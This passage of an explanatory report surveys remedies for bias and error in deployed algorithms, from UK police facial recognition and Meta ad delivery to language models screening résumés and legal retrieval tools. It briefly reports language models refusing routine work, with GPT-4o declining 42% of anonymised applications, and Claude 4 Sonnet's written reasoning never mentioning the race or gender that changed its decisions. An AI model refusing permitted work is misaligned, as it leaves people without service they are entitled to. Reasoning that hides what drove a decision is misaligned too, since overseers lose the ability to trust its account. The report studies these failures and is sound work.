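The Home Office took that position when it published the NPL's results in December 2025. It said the manual checks reduced the risk of investigating the wrong person, and that police had reissued their training and guidance. By November 2025 forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, according to Wilding and Boffey, but nobody knew how many people officers had questioned after a false match. Quinn reports that the Association of Police and Crime Commissioners said the absence of known harm was "more by luck than design".

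The Home Office also asked the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, to examine the system. The inspectorate's November 2026 report found that some investigators did not know that a match was intelligence rather than evidence, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which draws on The Guardian's coverage. Some did not make enough further enquiries before acting, and in a small number of cases officers relied so heavily on the match that they acted inappropriately. Users also submitted blurred pictures or pictures with several faces, which made the matches less reliable.

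Police made 291,341 retrospective searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% (about 216,000) returned at least one possible match for someone to check, according to CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by a company that sells face-comparison software. That share is higher than the 56% the council recorded before it raised the threshold, though the two figures may not cover the same databases.

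CaraComp also reports that police did not always record their use of the system, which weakens any reassurance about harm. The government had asked the inspectorate to look at whether the bias had affected people, according to Parallel Parliament's *Police*. But if officers did not record that a match led them to a suspect, no one can later count the suspects who were innocent. The inspectorate's findings show that the checks were too uneven to replace a correction that the police had already tried and withdrawn, though not that the checks usually fail.

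The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, learned of the bias only in late November 2025, more than a year after the police chiefs did. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), it called this disappointing, given its regular contact with the Home Office and the police. It has since audited five forces' use of facial recognition and made 107 recommendations, some about checking accuracy and reducing bias. The forces accepted all 107 at least in part, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*.

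#### The replacement

The Home Office's other remedy was a new algorithm from the company Idemia. In December 2025, the Home Office expected to begin operational tests early in 2026. By 4 November 2026, more than two years after police chiefs learned of the bias, the algorithm was still not in general use. The Home Office said that day in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* that forces would be able to roll it out "from next year".

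Upgrading the old software might have helped sooner. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that the NPL had tested version 5.5, that Cognitec was selling version 5.9 by 2025, and that the company's entries in American government tests improved considerably between 2018 and 2024. But an upgrade would not necessarily have removed the gap. The system that performed best as of March 2025 made 358 false matches among West African women over 65 for every one among Eastern European men aged 35 to 50, according to research reported by the Federation of American Scientists and cited by CaraComp.

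The Home Office now describes the Idemia algorithm as "without bias", but its own *Summary* (2025) of the NPL's test reports only that at some settings accuracy is high and does not vary significantly between groups. It also leaves room for the police to change the settings nationally "as a matter of operational policy". If forces complain again that they are getting too few leads, they could lower the new threshold as they lowered the old one.

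Small changes to the threshold can matter. The NPL also tested the software that London's police use on live camera pictures. ID Tech Wire reports that it found no statistically significant difference between groups at a threshold of 0.60, but a significant one at 0.58 and below. At 0.64 there were no false matches at all, which is reassuring, but a test with many more faces might still produce some. Anyone who claims that a face-recognition system is unbiased should therefore always state the threshold, and the deployer should have to repeat the test before changing that threshold.

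The government plans to require independent testing for bias by age, gender and race, and to create a watchdog that could seek a court order to stop a force from using a technology. Whether this would have prevented the 2024 reversal depends on whether the rules cover later threshold changes as well as the original purchase.

### Re-ranking search results at LinkedIn

Some companies have added corrections to large systems and kept them useful. On LinkedIn, a model ranks the candidates who match a recruiter's search. If it systematically ranks women lower, recruiters may never get to their profiles.

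In *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems*, Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019) describe LinkedIn's solution. The system calculates the shares of women and men among all candidates who match a search, then fills the list from the top. It normally adds the highest-scoring candidate left. If that would leave a group below its share of the list so far, it adds the highest-scoring candidate from that group instead. When 40% of the matching candidates are women, the first ten results include at least four women and the first 25 include at least ten.

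LinkedIn tested this by giving some recruiters the new ranking and others the old one. The number of searches with representative results almost tripled, without a significant change in business measures such as how often recruiters contacted candidates. LinkedIn then introduced the new ranking for all users of its recruiting product. LinkedIn ran the test itself, but the random comparison on real searches makes it stronger evidence than most in this field.

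The correction changes which candidates recruiters see, but not whom they hire or which candidates match the search. If few women match because the search uses a job title that men use more often, the list will have the same shortage of women.

In *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?*, Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju (2021) asked people to choose workers from ranked lists built with data from TaskRabbit, a site for hiring help with odd jobs. Fairer rankings generally led people to choose more candidates from the under-represented group, but the effect depended heavily on the kind of job and on the choosers' own gender biases.

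### Housing advertisements at Meta

Even when an advertiser on Facebook chooses a broad audience, Meta's system decides which members of it see the advertisement. The US Justice Department accused the company of allowing housing discrimination in those decisions. Under a 2022 settlement, Meta built the Variance Reduction System and began using it for housing advertisements in January 2023.

Once enough people have seen an advertisement, Meta's system compares their mix of sexes and estimated races with the mix in the audience the advertiser chose. If women are underrepresented among the viewers, the system adjusts the bids for further views so that more of them go to women. It uses totals rather than individuals' records, and it estimates race partly from names and places. By the end of 2023, Meta had to reduce the difference between the two mixes to 10% or less for 91.7% of the advertisements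 covered when comparing by sex, and for 81.0% by estimated race.

In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested Meta's system from outside the company by buying real advertisements. They found that the system reduced the differences in delivery. It also levelled down, because it raised advertisers' cost of reaching each person, so the same budget reached fewer people.

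They also criticise the settlement for counting views rather than people. If 100 men see a flat advertised once and 50 women see it twice, the two groups have equal views, but half as many women as men know about the flat. The loss was avoidable, because Imana and colleagues designed an alternative that reduced the differences while reaching more people in every group at a lower cost.

The settlement was due to expire in June 2026. Without an extension, Meta can then choose whether to keep the system. In 2022, the company said it would also use the method for job and credit advertisements, which the settlement did not require.

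### Searching for a less discriminatory credit model

Lenders in the United States have mostly avoided setting different thresholds for different groups and have looked for a different model instead. Several models can be about equally accurate overall but make mistakes about different people. A lender can train many versions with different features and settings, discard those that predict defaults appreciably worse than the current model, and choose the one with the smallest gap in approvals between groups. The chosen model never uses an applicant's race.

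Upstart's outside investigators searched in this way, and the only version they found with a smaller gap was somewhat less accurate. Their search does not prove that no better version exists. Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024), in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*, developed a method for simple scoring models that either produces a model with a smaller gap that meets the lender's limits on errors, or proves that no model of that type does. Using real consumer-finance data, they found several cases of discrimination that the lender could have avoided without exceeding those limits.

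A long search can also select a version whose gap looks small partly by chance. Suppose a lender tests 100 versions that all have the same true gap, and measures each with an independent standard error of two percentage points. The best-scoring version will appear to have a gap about five points smaller than its true one. Versions tested on the same applicants share some of their errors, so the understatement is usually smaller, but the lender still needs to measure the chosen version on applicants not used in the search. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2025) argues that no formal definition of a better alternative works without such fresh data, and concludes that the legal test has to be whether a lender's search was reasonable.

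Any fault in the label also affects the search. A lender knows whether people repaid only if it gave them a loan, so a version of the model can look accurate and fair on past borrowers and still misjudge people whom earlier models turned away.

American lenders have had a legal reason to search for alternative models, because a practice that excludes one group more than another can be unlawful if a less discriminatory one would serve the business as well. In January 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said its examiners had used freely available software to look for alternatives to lenders' credit models. Three months later the president ordered federal agencies to give low priority to cases based on such unequal effects, and in November 2025 the bureau proposed removing liability for them from its lending rules.

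## Reducing bias and error in language models

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, then trained further to follow instructions. An employer can give it a job description and a résumé and ask whether to interview the candidate. Employers usually rent the model from a developer such as OpenAI or Google, so they cannot see its training data or retrain it.

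Most of the remedies described so far can't be applied to language models. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) point out in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* that a language model can rate candidates without any records of how people rated past applicants, so there is no hiring label to correct. The same model is also used for thousands of other tasks, so a change that helps with hiring may do harm elsewhere.

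The remaining remedies act at different points:

| Remedy | What it changes | Who can usually apply it |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the prompt | The request | Deployer |
| Removing names and other signals | The input | Deployer |
| Retrieving source documents | The material the model answers from | Deployer or developer |
| Filters | Which answers get through | Deployer or developer |
| Training on human preferences | The model itself | Developer |
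| Internal correction | The model's calculations as it runs | Anyone who holds the model's files |

Researchers mostly test for bias by giving a model the same application several times and changing only the name or another sign of the applicant's group. Any consistent difference in the answers must come from that change.

### Telling the model not to discriminate

The simplest remedy is to add an instruction to the prompt. Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, tested this on Claude 2.0, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They gave it 70 yes/no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan or a visa, and varied the person's age, race and gender. Without the added instruction, Claude favoured women, non-binary people and people who were not white, and disfavoured people over 60. Telling it that the law forbids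 considering such characteristics cut the average effect to about 0.15 in log-odds, enough to raise a 50% chance of a "yes" to about 54%. The answers still correlated closely with the original ones (about 0.92), so the instruction had not made the decisions arbitrary.

Each of those cases was only a paragraph long, whereas Gaebler and colleagues used the résumés and interview transcripts of 801 applicants for teaching jobs in Texas. GPT-3.5 gave moderately higher scores to applications with women's or minority names, and telling it to follow federal anti-discrimination guidelines did not change that pattern.

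Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, showed that anti-bias instructions can work in one setting and fail in another. They tested four such instructions on résumés with different names. In a simple prompt, the gaps in interview rates were close to zero. They then added a company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details and the same instructions, the gap between black and white candidates rose from 2 to 11 percentage points in Mistral Small, and to between 6 and 9 points in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured black candidates over white ones and women over men.

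Requiring the commercial models to give reasons before deciding removed the gap, but the gap returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Karvonen and Marks suspected that phrases about diversity in Meta's description had caused the bias, but deleting those phrases made little difference. A deployer therefore can't tell from reading a prompt whether it will produce biased decisions.

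The 2026 evidence also gives little support for using instructions to reduce bias. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) gave five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, 60 résumés in Japanese format. Women's names raised the overall score by 0.16 points on a ten-point scale. Telling the models to ignore the candidate's name and gender lowered the difference to 0.14 points, a change well within the margin of error. They tried only one wording, so another might work better.

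Asking a model for reasons is no more dependable. In *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026), this slightly widened the gap between the best- and worst-treated groups on average across 18 models, though it helped in some models and did harm in others.

### Removing names and other signals

If telling a model to disregard the name doesn't work, the deployer can delete the name. Doing so removed nearly all of the advantage for women in Hoffstedde and colleagues' test, but this was inevitable because the two versions of each résumé differed only in the name.

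Real résumés contain clues to ethnicity and gender besides names. Tan and colleagues wrote 100 résumés without names for jobs in Singapore, then added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies associated with particular ethnic groups and genders. The models identified the intended ethnicity almost perfectly, mainly from the languages, and inferred gender from the hobbies and activities. They tended to rank résumés with Chinese or white markers highest and those with Malay or Indian markers lowest. Hobbies that suggest useful skills might partly explain these rankings, but in a further test where résumés differed only in the language listed, all four models tested chose the version associated with Chinese applicants most often.

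The researchers chose strongly stereotyped markers, so real résumés may produce smaller gaps. Still, a deployer that wants to hide an applicant's group has to remove more than the name. It could also leave out hobbies, and languages when the job does not need them. Some clues are harder to remove because they are also qualifications. In Karvonen and Marks's tests, an affiliation with a historically black college was enough to shift decisions.

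Removing names from applications can also stop a model from evaluating them. When Hoffstedde and colleagues used a program to replace each name with a placeholder, GPT-4o refused to evaluate 42% of the applications. If an employer's software treated a missing score as a low one, it would reject applicants because their names had been removed.

### Training on human preferences

Developers usually train a language model on people's judgments of its answers, so that it produces more of the kind people prefer. This can reduce open prejudice while leaving less visible prejudice in place. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave 12 models texts in African American English or standard American English and asked about the writers without mentioning race. In hypothetical trials where the defendant's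 text was the only evidence, the models chose conviction 68.7% of the time for African American English and 62.1% for standard English.

To see what preference training had changed, the researchers compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, its successor trained on human feedback. They rated the adjectives that each model associated most strongly with African Americans on a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). The average rose from −0.2 to 1.0 when the prompt named the group, but stayed at about −1 when the prompt only quoted the dialect. The models may differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training, but it shows that a large improvement on one test need not carry over to the other.

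Newer models have the same split. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested 19 models, including GPT-5. All 19 were more likely to label a person "hireable" if the text used a black or Arab name instead of a white one, on average by 3.1 percentage points for black names and 7.6 for Arab names. All 19 were less likely to do so if an introduction was in African American English, by 30.5 points on average. The dialect test used only 15 pairs of introductions, so the size of that gap is uncertain.

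Törnberg suggests that developers corrected the bias that auditors can most easily see. An employer could therefore test its system by swapping names on résumés, conclude that the system slightly favours black applicants, and then use it on transcripts of spoken interviews, where it may penalise many of the same people.

Switching to another model may not help much either. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) found that the training after a model's initial stage made different models' demographic biases more alike. If so, an applicant who scores low because of bias in one employer's model is more likely to face the same bias at the next employer, even if that employer uses a different model.

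### Filters and internal corrections

A filter checks a model's answers and blocks those that break a rule. This can stop slurs or openly racist explanations, but a biased rejection of a job applicant usually contains nothing a filter could detect. Karvonen and Marks searched models' explanations for mentions of race or gender, by keyword and by having GPT-4o read them, and found none, even though interview rates differed by race and gender. They also examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender, and found that its written reasoning never mentioned either.

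Karvonen and Marks then tried to remove the information inside the model. As a language model processes text, it represents each word as a long list of numbers. The researchers gave the model short artificial examples about black and white people, averaged the lists for each group, and took the difference between the two averages as a "direction" for race. They found a direction for gender in the same way. For any new text, they moved each list to the midpoint between the groups along that direction:

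*v*′ = *v* − (*v* · *u* − *b*) *u*

Here *v* is the original list, *u* is the direction (scaled to length 1), *v* · *u* measures how far the list lies along that direction, and *b* is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. Suppose examples about black people average 2 along the direction and examples about white people average 4. The midpoint is 3, so résumés that measure 2.1 and 3.8 both move to 3. The rest of the information in each list stays the same.

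In the realistic prompts where instructions had failed, this kept the gaps below 2.5 percentage points in every test, and usually below one point. It also worked when the only sign of race was a college, although the researchers had found the direction using other examples. Two of the four models lost little general ability, while the other two lost 1.1 and 3.7 percentage points on a standard test of knowledge.

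This remedy has the best results of those tested on biased decisions, but most deployers cannot use it. It requires access to the model's internal calculations, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not give to ordinary customers. Karvonen and Marks tested it only on openly available models, for two racial groups and two genders. Whether it would reduce bias against older applicants or speakers of a dialect is unknown.

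### Overcorrection

A remedy for bias can also go too far. In 2024 Google's Gemini produced pictures of racially diverse Nazis. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, use this to illustrate a wider problem, that developers often count any difference in how a model treats groups as bias. Sometimes the facts or the law require a difference. For example, compulsory military service in the United States applies to men but not women, and a shop that bans headgear may have to make an exception for a hijab but not for a baseball cap.

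Wang and colleagues wrote 16,000 multiple-choice questions. In half of them the right answer distinguishes between groups, and in the other half it treats them alike. GPT-4o and a smaller Google model, Gemma-2 9b, scored nearly perfectly on two established bias tests but seldom above 0.75 on the new measures. The researchers then added four published anti-bias instructions to the prompts of three larger models. The instructions nearly always made the models worse at recognising differences that matter. A model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation might afterwards answer that neither sex was.

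The effect was much larger on questions about values, such as which of two stereotypes does more harm, but people can reasonably dispute those answers. The factual and legal questions are firmer evidence, and the instructions made most results on them worse too. Telling models to pay more attention to group differences didn't solve the problem, because they then drew distinctions where they shouldn't have.

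Whether a deployer should tell a model to ignore race depends on the task. A hiring system rarely has a good reason to consider race, but a system that advises doctors may need to, as with the cancer formulas that Zink and colleagues studied. In such cases, that instruction could make the advice worse.

In hiring, overcorrection means favouring the group that employers have traditionally disfavoured. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, asked 14 models whether to invite applicants for a telephone interview, using 24,024 pairs of profiles that differed only in whether the name was typically black or typically white. The one model from 2023, GPT-3.5-turbo, favoured white names by 2.1 percentage points. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four had no significant gap. These results suggest that preference training may have overcorrected,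 but the study could not test that directly.

The older bias in favour of men has not disappeared, and it may show up when models are asked a different question. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five mostly older models to estimate a salary for each of 2,484 résumés. Every model gave the male versions a higher average estimate, by 1% to 3%. Part of the gap came from stereotyped wording that the researchers had added, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. With the wording held constant, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of the four models told to act as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one when they were told to act as a senior expert. An employer that corrected its system for favouring women when selecting people for interview could still end up offering women less money.

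### Retrieval and factual error

Language models also make false statements, which researchers call hallucinations. For example, they cite court cases that never happened. The usual remedy is retrieval, in which the system searches a collection of documents, adds the most relevant passages to the prompt, and tells the model to answer from them. This helps when the model lacks a fact or recalls it incorrectly, but not when the search returns the wrong passage or the model misreads the right one.

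In legal research, substantial error can remain even when models use retrieval. Dahl and colleagues (2024) found that models without retrieval hallucinated in 58% to 88% of answers about federal court cases, according to *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026). Magesh and colleagues (2025) tested commercial tools that use retrieval, including products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, and found that they hallucinated more than 17% of the time, according to *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026). The two studies used different questions, so the gap between their figures does not measure the benefit of retrieval.

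Error rates in 2026 depend heavily on how the system is built. In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) combined two search methods with four models and asked the resulting systems 317 questions about EU data protection law and a national civil code. The table gives the share of answers with at least one claim that the reference material did not support.

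| Search method and model | Data protection law | Civil code |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords, GPT-4 | 30.9% | 15.5% |
| Keywords, GPT-5 | 20.1% | 8.3% |
| Meaning, GPT-4 | 20.1% | 9.5% |
| Meaning, GPT-5 | 36.2% | 22.0% |
| Meaning, Llama 3.1 (8B) | 48.3% | 32.1% |

Replacing GPT-4 with GPT-5 cut the share of faulty answers by a third or more when passages were found by keyword search. When the search matched passages by meaning, the same change nearly doubled the share of faulty answers on data protection law and more than doubled it on the civil code. A firm that upgrades its model because the upgrade improved another tool could make its own tool less reliable.

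Longer answers are also more likely to contain an error. The best system on data protection law made an average of 18 claims per answer, and only 1.5% of its claims were unsupported. If errors occurred independently, 1 − 0.985¹⁸, or about 24%, of its answers would contain at least one unsupported claim, which is close to the 20% observed. A vendor could truthfully advertise the 1.5% figure, but a lawyer who relies on the whole answer needs to know the 20% figure.

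These were research systems, so commercial products may do better or worse. Some unsupported claims may still be correct. But *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* cites reports of hallucinations outside experiments, in prominent law firms' court filings as recently as April 2026.

Checking that a cited case exists catches only the simplest errors. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that tests should also check whether the source supports the claim in the relevant jurisdiction and on the relevant date. Tests should also include separate cases for questions with a false assumption. If a tenant asks how to use a right that the law does not give them, the system has to correct that assumption before answering. Das and colleagues found high error rates on such questions written by legal experts.

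Retrieval does little to reduce biased judgments, since there is no document to look up that shows which of two equally qualified people to interview. It might even increase bias, because it adds background material to the prompt. In Karvonen and Marks's tests, including a company's description of its own culture was enough to bring bias back.

### How to test a remedy

A deployer cannot know from published results whether a remedy will work in its own system. To test it, the deployer should start with real past cases and the complete prompt it plans to use, including company details and any retrieved documents. It should then make copies of each case that differ only in signs of group membership, and run them all with and without the remedy. The signs should include more than names. For a hiring system, they should also include languages, colleges, ages and, where the model reads people's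 own words, dialect.

Only pairs that receive different decisions count towards the gap. Of the 24,024 pairs in Gao and colleagues' test of GPT-3.5-turbo, 953 favoured the white name and 443 the black name, a gap of 2.1 percentage points. A small test could easily miss a gap that size. With 500 pairs and the same rate of disagreement, about 29 pairs would differ, and the margin of error would be about ±2.1 points (1.96 × √29 / 500). With 5,000 pairs, it would be about ±0.7 points. Testing several name pairs on one résumé helps less than testing the same number of separate résumés, because the answers for one résumé are related.

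The test should measure the decision the system will make. A one-point difference in score may not matter if everyone above 60 gets an interview, but it can exclude a person if only the highest scorers do. In Gaebler and colleagues' data, white applicants were selected less often than black applicants if the employer required the top score of 5, and more often if it also accepted a 4, though the sample was too small for precise estimates. If the system also suggests salaries or writes summaries, those need separate tests. The deployer should count refusals as outcomes and compare them across groups.

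The deployer also needs cases with known good answers to check that the remedy has not made the system less accurate. If the task ever requires distinguishing between groups, some of these cases should require it too. For a research tool, someone with the right expertise has to read the cited sources. The deployer should test the model by itself even if staff will review its output, because people may follow biased advice.

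A test result applies only to the version tested. Gao and colleagues tested three OpenAI models, released in 2023, 2024 and 2026. The racial gap was 2.1 points in favour of white names in the first, 0.6 points in favour of black names in the second, and not significant in the third. An instruction written to counter the first model's bias could have made the second model's bias worse. The deployer should therefore keep its test cases, use a fixed version of the model if the developer offers one, and repeat the test before accepting a model update or a change to the prompt, the search method or the document collection.

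## Having a person review the output

A deployer that doesn't trust a model to act alone can have a person check the output before acting on it. In the benefit office, a caseworker would read each flagged claim and decide whether to send the letter. *Better together* (Corrêa, 2025) identifies three claims in the literature that link such oversight to fairness, including that it can help reduce bias and error and that it can make a person accountable. A caseworker can be accountable for a decision without having improved it, so the claim about bias and error needs separate evidence.

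To remove mistakes, reviewers have to notice them, know the right answer better than the model does, and have the time and authority to overrule it. They also must not add their own bias. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, adds that the mistake has to be detectable. If the taxi driver's payslips aren't in the file, even an expert can't tell that the model misjudged his income.

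Laws often rely on reviewers meeting these conditions. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, bills, guidance papers and similar documents. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by machine, a restriction an agency can avoid by having someone approve every output. Fourteen depended on staff using their discretion to overrule the algorithm, and seven required "meaningful" oversight without defining it. Green argues that people mostly can't do what these policies require, and that the policies therefore make bad systems look safe and shift the blame to front-line staff. After Detroit police arrested a black man because of a false face match, their chief blamed sloppy investigators, although he put the software's error rate at 96%.

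### How review can add errors

Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions and 2% of them are wrong. Reviewers catch 40% of the wrong decisions and overrule 3% of the correct ones.

| | Outputs | Overruled | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 200 | 80 | 120 |
| Correct outputs | 9,800 | 294 | 294 |
| Total | 10,000 | 374 | 414 |

Review removes 80 errors and adds 294, so the total number of errors more than doubles. The reviewers wrongly change 3% of correct outputs, but there are so many correct outputs that these new errors outnumber the ones they catch. At five minutes a case, the review also takes 833 hours, or about 22 weeks for one full-time employee.

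Review reduces the number of errors only if

share of outputs that are wrong > *f* / (*c* + *f*)

where *c* is the share of wrong outputs that reviewers catch and *f* is the share of correct outputs that they overrule. Here the break-even point is 0.03 / 0.43, or about 7%. If the model were wrong 10% of the time, the same reviewers would remove 400 errors and add 270. A developer who then cut the model's error rate to 2% would turn a useful check into a harmful one.

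This count gives all mistakes equal weight. The 80 corrections would still outweigh the 294 new errors if each correction prevented more than 3.7 times as much harm as a new error causes. That could be true if the corrections stop wrongful evictions and the new errors only delay payments.

### Whether reviewers notice mistakes

People tend to accept automated advice even when other information contradicts it, which researchers call automation bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology study, cites a 2017 meta-analysis in which wrong advice from clinical software raised the risk of a wrong judgement by 26%.

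Laboratory studies may overstate automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found the bias in nine studies and none in four. Many of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task, and the effect was weaker or absent when experts did tasks like their usual work. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the West Point military academy had about 61% lower odds than the general public of following wrong advice on an easy identification task (margin of error 19% to 81%).

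Expertise doesn't remove the problem. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a randomised trial that Jabbour and colleagues published in JAMA in 2023. They showed 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants short case histories of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and asked how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were as causes. Each clinician was asked to judge two cases alone, three with a reasonably accurate model, and three with a model the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians also saw a heatmap of the parts of the X-ray that the model had relied on.

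| Advice | Change in accuracy without heatmap | Change with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The clinicians' accuracy without advice was 73.0%, so they would have diagnosed better by ignoring the biased model. The heatmaps seemed to recover 2.3 points of the loss, with a margin of error from −2.7 to 7.2, so a modest benefit is possible but not established. The clinicians did the test as an online survey. With a real patient, they could have examined the person or ordered another test, and would have had more reason to be careful.

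A reviewer may find bias even harder to notice than error, because bias may be visible only across many cases. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 Americans recruited online screen résumés for 16 occupations. Each time, participants had four minutes to choose three of five candidates for interview. Two white men and two men from one other group were about equally qualified, and the fifth candidate was clearly unsuitable. The researchers simulated the AI's recommendations so they could control the bias.

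Without AI advice, participants gave white candidates most of the interviews for high-status jobs 49% of the time. This rose to 90% when the AI recommended only white candidates and fell to 9% when it recommended only non-white candidates. When the AI had a milder bias, modelled on real systems, it favoured white candidates about 74% of the time, and participants favoured them 75% of the time. Some participants moved towards the AI's advice even though they called it poor or unimportant.

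The disparity in interviews was smaller than the 90% figure suggests. Participants had to choose two men from one group and one from the other, so white candidates got about 63% of the interviews. The four men were also equally qualified, so following the AI never meant choosing a worse candidate. Recruiters with a stake in the result might resist the AI more when it recommends someone worse. Still, the design shows why review can miss discrimination. Each recommendation was defensible by itself, and only a count of many choices would have revealed the pattern.

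### Whether reviewers know better

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but did worse than whichever of people or AI performed better alone by 0.23 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

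The result depended heavily on who was better alone. When people were better, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, it fell short of the AI by 0.54. Two tasks from one of the studies illustrate the difference:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

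Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If so, human review may work poorly for the many deployers who bought a model because it predicts better than their staff.

The pattern has persisted with generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 newer papers. The combination beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations and fell short of the better of the two by 0.35. The second figure rests on 171 comparisons, because few of the papers tested the AI alone, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work. A separate 2025 review of 52 clinical studies also found that teams of doctors and AI did no better than AI alone, Medical Economics reports. In one trial with 50 doctors, the median score for diagnostic reasoning was 74 without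 ChatGPT and 76 with it, while ChatGPT alone scored about 92, according to Stanford HAI's *Can AI Improve Medical Diagnostic Accuracy?*

These averages combine experiments with widely differing results, and they measure overall performance. A model that beats staff on most cases may still do worse than them on unusual cases or for a group it serves badly. Reviewers can also know things that the model doesn't. Green cites an evaluation of a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call screeners overrode many of its errors. A deployer therefore needs to know whether its staff beat the model on the cases they will review.

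### The reviewers' own biases

People can both introduce bias into AI systems and help reduce it, as Hashky and Ragan (2026) note in *A Systematic Review on Human Roles, Solutions, and Methodological Approaches*. American judges' use of risk tools shows how human review can introduce bias. Green cites studies from several jurisdictions in which judges often overrode a tool's recommendation to release a defendant, and were harsher on black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Judges see evidence that the score leaves out, which might explain part of the difference.

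*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) describes a controlled experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. The researchers recruited 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Germany and Italy. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The applicants were members of the public who had earlier added up numbers against the clock and decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned more if they picked someone who had done well.

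About a third of the participants decided alone. Another third got recommendations from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest got them from a "generic" model that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers warned this last group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the generic model as often as the fair one, so their review did not keep out the generic model's bias. Without a model, they favoured women and Germans. With the fair model, they still favoured Germans but not women, and with the generic model they discriminated against women and Italians. Their own preferences for a gender or nationality also affected their choices, as much with a model as without one.

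This happened even though the professionals didn't defer to the models much. When a model's output clearly favoured one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by always agreeing with the model. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals trusted the AI too little, but even this small influence was evidently enough to bring a model's bias into their decisions. The experiment may not predict behaviour at work, since average earnings were only about €4 to €6 and adding up numbers doesn't represent a real job well.

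### Time and authority

Reviewers are less likely to correct a mistake if correcting it is more work than accepting it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,784 people, who left more of an AI's wrong labels in place when changing them took extra effort. Some agencies require a written reason and a supervisor's approval for each override. This may stop careless overrides, but it also makes agreeing easier than overriding. Asking reviewers for a reason whether they agree or override would remove that incentive, but each case would take longer.

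Careful review can take as long as doing the job by hand. In workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), most participants who had to oversee an AI that graded exams began by grading every exam themselves and comparing the marks. Some later proposed checking only the exams where a mistake was most likely or would matter most, such as those given no points or a narrow fail.

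Formal authority to overrule a model isn't always enough either. Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed 13 of the professionals in their study, who saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer rules on when to overrule a model, and feedback on whether their decisions had been right. Without feedback, a reviewer can't learn which of the model's mistakes to look for.

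### Explaining the output to the reviewer

Developers often try to fix human review by showing reviewers why the model gave its answer. The aim is appropriate reliance, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect and act accordingly.

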